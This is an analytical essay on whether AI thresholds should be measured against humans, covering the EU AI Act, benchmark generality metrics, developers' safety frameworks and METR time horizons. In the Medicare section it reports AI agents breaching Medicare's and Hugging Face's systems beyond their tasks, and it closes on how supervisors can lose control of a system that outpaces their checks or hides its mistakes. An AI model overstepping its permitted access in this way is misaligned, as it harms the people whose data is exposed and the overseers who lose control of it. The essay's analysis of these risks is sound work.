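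Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why the standard should be humans rather than apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling. People are good at learning language, but they are bad at long arithmetic and can't sense electric fields in water. A standard based on human strengths leaves out abilities we lack. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways we aren't used to. They conclude that one absurd mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high IQ score does not show that a system has it.

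Chilson and Schwitzgebel show that no single set of weights is correct, but this doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. If one system beats another on every task, it ranks higher under any weights. Scores on different benchmarks also correlate strongly across language models, so many reasonable weightings would rank those models in a similar order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite poor correlations between abilities across species, but the studies of primates found fairly strong ones. Their objection is much more serious for comparisons between people and AI systems, because each is far ahead of the other on some tasks, so the ranking depends on the weights.

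The question about apes does not give a better standard, since an ape's abilities are as particular as ours. But it shows that choosing humans as the standard needs a justification, which has to come from the standard's purpose.

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reach a more confident conclusion, arguing that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models do too. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, they require both breadth (ability in several domains) and depth (strong performance within them) for general intelligence. They describe three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the middle includes winning olympiad medals and solving doctoral-level problems, and the highest is revolutionary discovery. They judge that the leading models have reached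 the first two tiers and observe that few humans reach the third.

Chen and colleagues do not require a generally intelligent system to do everything people can do. No person can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, yet we still consider people generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues also accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, so their disagreement with Chilson and Schwitzgebel is smaller than it looks. Both positions allow a system to be generally intelligent without resembling a person.

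Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collects replies from philosophers. Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues start from a definition that refers to almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismiss tasks involving movement as a human-centred requirement. Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because an enormous table of prepared answers could produce the same replies without being intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises Chen and colleagues' comment for switching from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which has its own meaning.

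Story's objection is good because it shows that the verdict depends on which tasks count as cognitive. Maudlin's matters less for safety, because a table of prepared answers that could guide someone through making a weapon would be just as dangerous if it weren't intelligent. Even if Chen and colleagues are right, a regulator would learn only that a system had crossed the threshold, not which abilities to worry about.

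### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model, without using the term "human-level", as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, suggest that a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on a large amount of data.

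In practice, the European Commission looks mainly at how much computation was used to train a model. Its *General FAQ* explains that a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above this computation threshold may still lack significant generality, and one below it may have enough to qualify.

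The strictest obligations apply to models with "systemic risk". The *AI Act* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed in training. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens.

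The law allows for cases where the presumption is wrong. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

Computation has the advantage that developers can calculate it before a model exists. But it doesn't measure the breadth or level of a model's abilities, and better methods keep increasing what a given amount of computation can achieve. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold chosen in 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

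A more basic problem is that the Act's rules on systemic risk apply only to models already classed as general-purpose. A model that did one dangerous thing very well and nothing else would not qualify, however much computation went into it. Only the Act's other rules could cover it, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose.

### Measuring generality for the law

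In 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published several studies by outside researchers on how to measure these properties directly. One, by Burden and colleagues, addresses "significant generality". The team includes José Hernández-Orallo, who helped devise the generality measure based on success curves.

The ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) method begins with more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows detailed written criteria to rate how much each question demands of several abilities. A question might require little searching but a lot of logical reasoning. The model under test then answers the questions. For each ability, the evaluators plot the model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more of another ability. The model's score for that ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

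Burden and colleagues start with 14 domains but keep four:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The four scores are then combined into one measure of "generality". The ordinary average is the simplest option, but it hides unevenness. Geometric and harmonic averages penalise unevenness, and requiring a pass in several domains penalises it more directly.

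The choice of average made little difference for the 15 models in the sample. OpenAI's o1 scored 5.33 on the ordinary average and 5.19 on the harmonic average, and the gap was smaller for most models. This shows that the models' scores were fairly even across the four domains, all of which can be tested with text. The study left out domains such as planning, navigation, understanding other minds and judging one's own confidence, where the same models' scores might have been less even.

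The threshold matters much more. Burden and colleagues suggest that a score of about 4 matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model, and give GPT-4o as an example of a model that qualifies. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table, so it would narrowly fail, as would Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 3.73. A much smaller DeepSeek model, with 14 billion parameters, would pass with 4.13. Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters score only 1.61 and 2.35, although the Act's recitals suggest that models of their size should count as general.

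Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a problem at level 3. A threshold of 4 would then mean problems that only one person in 10,000 can solve, which is far above what most people would call competent. The top of the scale would also be almost impossible to check, because confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a problem would take about 100,000 volunteers. Burden and colleagues propose testing people on moderately difficult problems and extrapolating, but that assumes the pattern continues where nobody has measured it.

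### Measuring high-impact capabilities

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, address the stricter category. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so other models are the yardstick here, not people. Hobbhahn and colleagues take four benchmarks of general knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming. They use the main factor behind the scores of more than 30 models to decide how much each benchmark counts:

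Score = 2.60 × knowledge + 3.27 × science + 2.30 × mathematics + 1.98 × programming − 5.25

Each result is a fraction between 0 and 1. The example threshold is GPT-4o's score of 0.99, though regulators would choose the reference model.

To save money, they suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on general knowledge would drop out before taking the other tests. This could exclude a strong but uneven model. One that scored 60% on knowledge and science and 90% on mathematics and programming would have a total of about 2.12, more than twice the threshold, but it would drop out after the first test. The percentages are only illustrative, but any minimum for general knowledge would exclude some specialists. A model that specializes in mathematics and programming might also be good at attacking computers.

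Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the threshold every six months as models improve. This follows from the legal definition, but it means a model could leave the category without becoming less dangerous. A model that could help someone attack a power station in January could still do so in July, after better models had raised the threshold.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, recognises that high capability and high risk are different. A model with unremarkable general scores might still help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Vanschoren therefore proposes supplementing capability tests with tests for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. To limit costs, the most expensive tests would apply only to models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. A specialised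 model released for a harmless purpose could therefore miss them.

### What AI companies' thresholds name

Three leading developers have published frameworks specifying which abilities will trigger extra precautions. They define the thresholds in terms of a harm, a kind of worker the system could replace or equal, or a speed-up in AI research. The table gives examples, including some from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

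| The threshold names | Developer | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A harm | OpenAI, 2025 | Helping people with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat |
| A harm | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Giving enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm |
| A worker | OpenAI, 2025 | Having the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant |
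| A worker | Anthropic, 2025 | Fully automating the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| A worker | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fully automating any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |
| A speed-up | Anthropic, 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
| A speed-up | OpenAI, 2025 | Producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

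These frameworks change often. The 2025 entries give that year's wording, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

Thresholds defined by a specific harm work best for a system with uneven abilities, because they don't depend on what else the system can do. They still involve people, but as the ones the system helps. To apply OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, evaluators have to estimate what a novice could do with the system but not without it.

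Thresholds that compare a system to a type of worker require many abilities at once. A junior researcher writes code, reads papers, notices when a result looks wrong and explains it to colleagues. A system that did three of these very well and one badly could transform a laboratory without being able to replace anyone in it. These thresholds can also be vague. The highest level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers to a "superhuman research scientist". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework does not define this term, and that no outside organisation evaluated GPT-5.5's ability to improve AI, although several evaluated its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

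A speed-up threshold measures the result people worry about, whatever mix of abilities produces it. But it is easy to misread. Anthropic clarified its wording after readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. The two can differ a lot. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run, doubling their speed on the other half makes the project only a third faster. A speed-up is also hard to confirm until it has been going on for some time, so any warning comes late.

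The thresholds also differ in when they require safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needs them before release, while one at "Critical" needs them even during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

That gap mattered by August 2026, when OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) identifies the new model as Astra and reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI did not need to decide whether Astra matched people overall. It also acted without waiting for proof of danger, which is a sensible way to use a threshold when tests are uncertain.

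### Task length in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares them with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. In early 2025, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Later systems have much longer horizons.

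This measure uses the time humans take on a task as a scale of difficulty, not a pass mark, so it shows gradual progress long before a system matches any human. At the historical rate of one doubling every seven months, a one-hour horizon would reach 16 hours in 28 months. People could start building defences well before then.

A time horizon measures a system's level of ability only on the kinds of task in the test. A one-hour horizon doesn't show that a system can do everything a person does in an hour. As with any scale based on human difficulty, a different mix of tasks could change the result considerably. The result also depends on the chosen success rate. METR found that horizons were about five times shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

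### Two systems with the same average

Two invented systems, one even and one uneven, show how differently these thresholds treat uneven abilities. The even system scores 4 in all four of Burden and colleagues' domains. The uneven system scores 6 in reasoning and in attention and search, but 2 in comprehension and in learning, so both systems average 4. Suppose that finding serious software flaws requires a score of at least 5 in reasoning and in attention and search, and that replacing a junior researcher requires at least 3.5 in every domain.

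| Threshold | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of at least 4 | Crosses it | Crosses it |
| Geometric average of at least 4 | Crosses it | Falls short (3.5) |
| Harmonic average of at least 4 | Crosses it | Falls short (3.0) |
| At least 4 in three of the four domains | Crosses it | Falls short (two domains) |
| Can replace a junior researcher | Crosses it | Falls short |
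| Can find serious software flaws | Falls short | Crosses it |

The 10^25 threshold is missing because it depends on how much computation went into each system, which can't be determined from the scores. Either system could come closer to a speed-up threshold. If a laboratory spends most of its time searching for errors in code, the uneven system might help more.

Penalising unevenness makes sense for deciding which system is general-purpose, but it can be a mistake for safety. In this example, every rule that penalises unevenness lets the uneven system through, even though it is the only one that can attack computers. A regulator could lower the required average until the uneven system crossed it, but this would also catch many weak generalists that pose little danger. It is simpler to test directly whether a system can find software flaws.

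### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

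A breach like this requires the ability to get into a system without permission. It also requires access, because even a highly skilled agent could not have entered the portal without a connection to it. And it depends on conduct, since an equally skilled agent might have stopped at the limits of its task. An agent could meet all three conditions while being far worse than people at most jobs, and a system that surpassed people at nearly everything might never cause a breach if it lacked access or respected the limits.

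An overall comparison with humans would therefore have helped little in predicting the incident. A threshold for cyber capabilities is more relevant, but it covers only ability. Access depends on what the developer connects the system to, and conduct has to be tested separately, by giving the system a chance to break a rule and seeing what it does. Vanschoren's proposal to measure harmful tendencies as well as capabilities would cover part of what the cyber threshold leaves out.

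Safeguards that begin at a model's release can also come too late. Axios reports that a different OpenAI model, then unreleased, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Capability thresholds also can't ensure that the people affected by a breach hear about it promptly. That requires a separate duty to report.

### The case for a human yardstick

There are still good reasons to compare AI systems with people. People supervise these systems, compete with them for work and defend computers and hospitals against them. Many protections also depend on human limits. A bank may rely on few criminals being able to forge a voice, and a software company may expect attackers to need months to find a flaw. When a system reaches human ability at one of these tasks, the protection may stop working. Yudkowsky's par-human rung describes this danger well.

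We can also measure human performance, at least on tasks of moderate difficulty, for example by asking 100 programmers to find a flaw and counting how many succeed. No other standard is as easy to explain to a legislator. The amount of computation that went into a system is a poor substitute because it doesn't measure what the system can do.

These arguments support comparing a system with particular people on a particular task, rather than waiting until it matches people on average across tasks. Defending a hospital, for example, depends on specific skills. Its security team needs to know whether an attacker can get past its defences, and the attacker's ability to write essays or do arithmetic is irrelevant.

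Even on a single task, human performance can be the wrong threshold, because software can easily make many attempts. An agent whose attacks succeed only 1% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. That makes it more dangerous than a human expert who succeeds half the time but can try only once. The threshold can also understate the danger when software carries out an attack of ordinary quality in minutes instead of weeks. Defenders can use AI too, so the relevant comparison may be with people and their tools. OpenAI's 2025 framework specifies those tools for biology, comparing a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021.

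Supervision also depends on whether people can check a system's work, rather than on whether the system matches them in ability. People can often check work they could not have done. The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that no mathematician could have found, and a patient can tell whether a treatment has relieved the pain. But a supervisor can lose control of a system that writes worse code than they do if it writes a million lines a day and they can read only a few thousand. A threshold for supervision should therefore compare how much the system produces, and how well it can hide its mistakes, with what its supervisors can check in the time they have.
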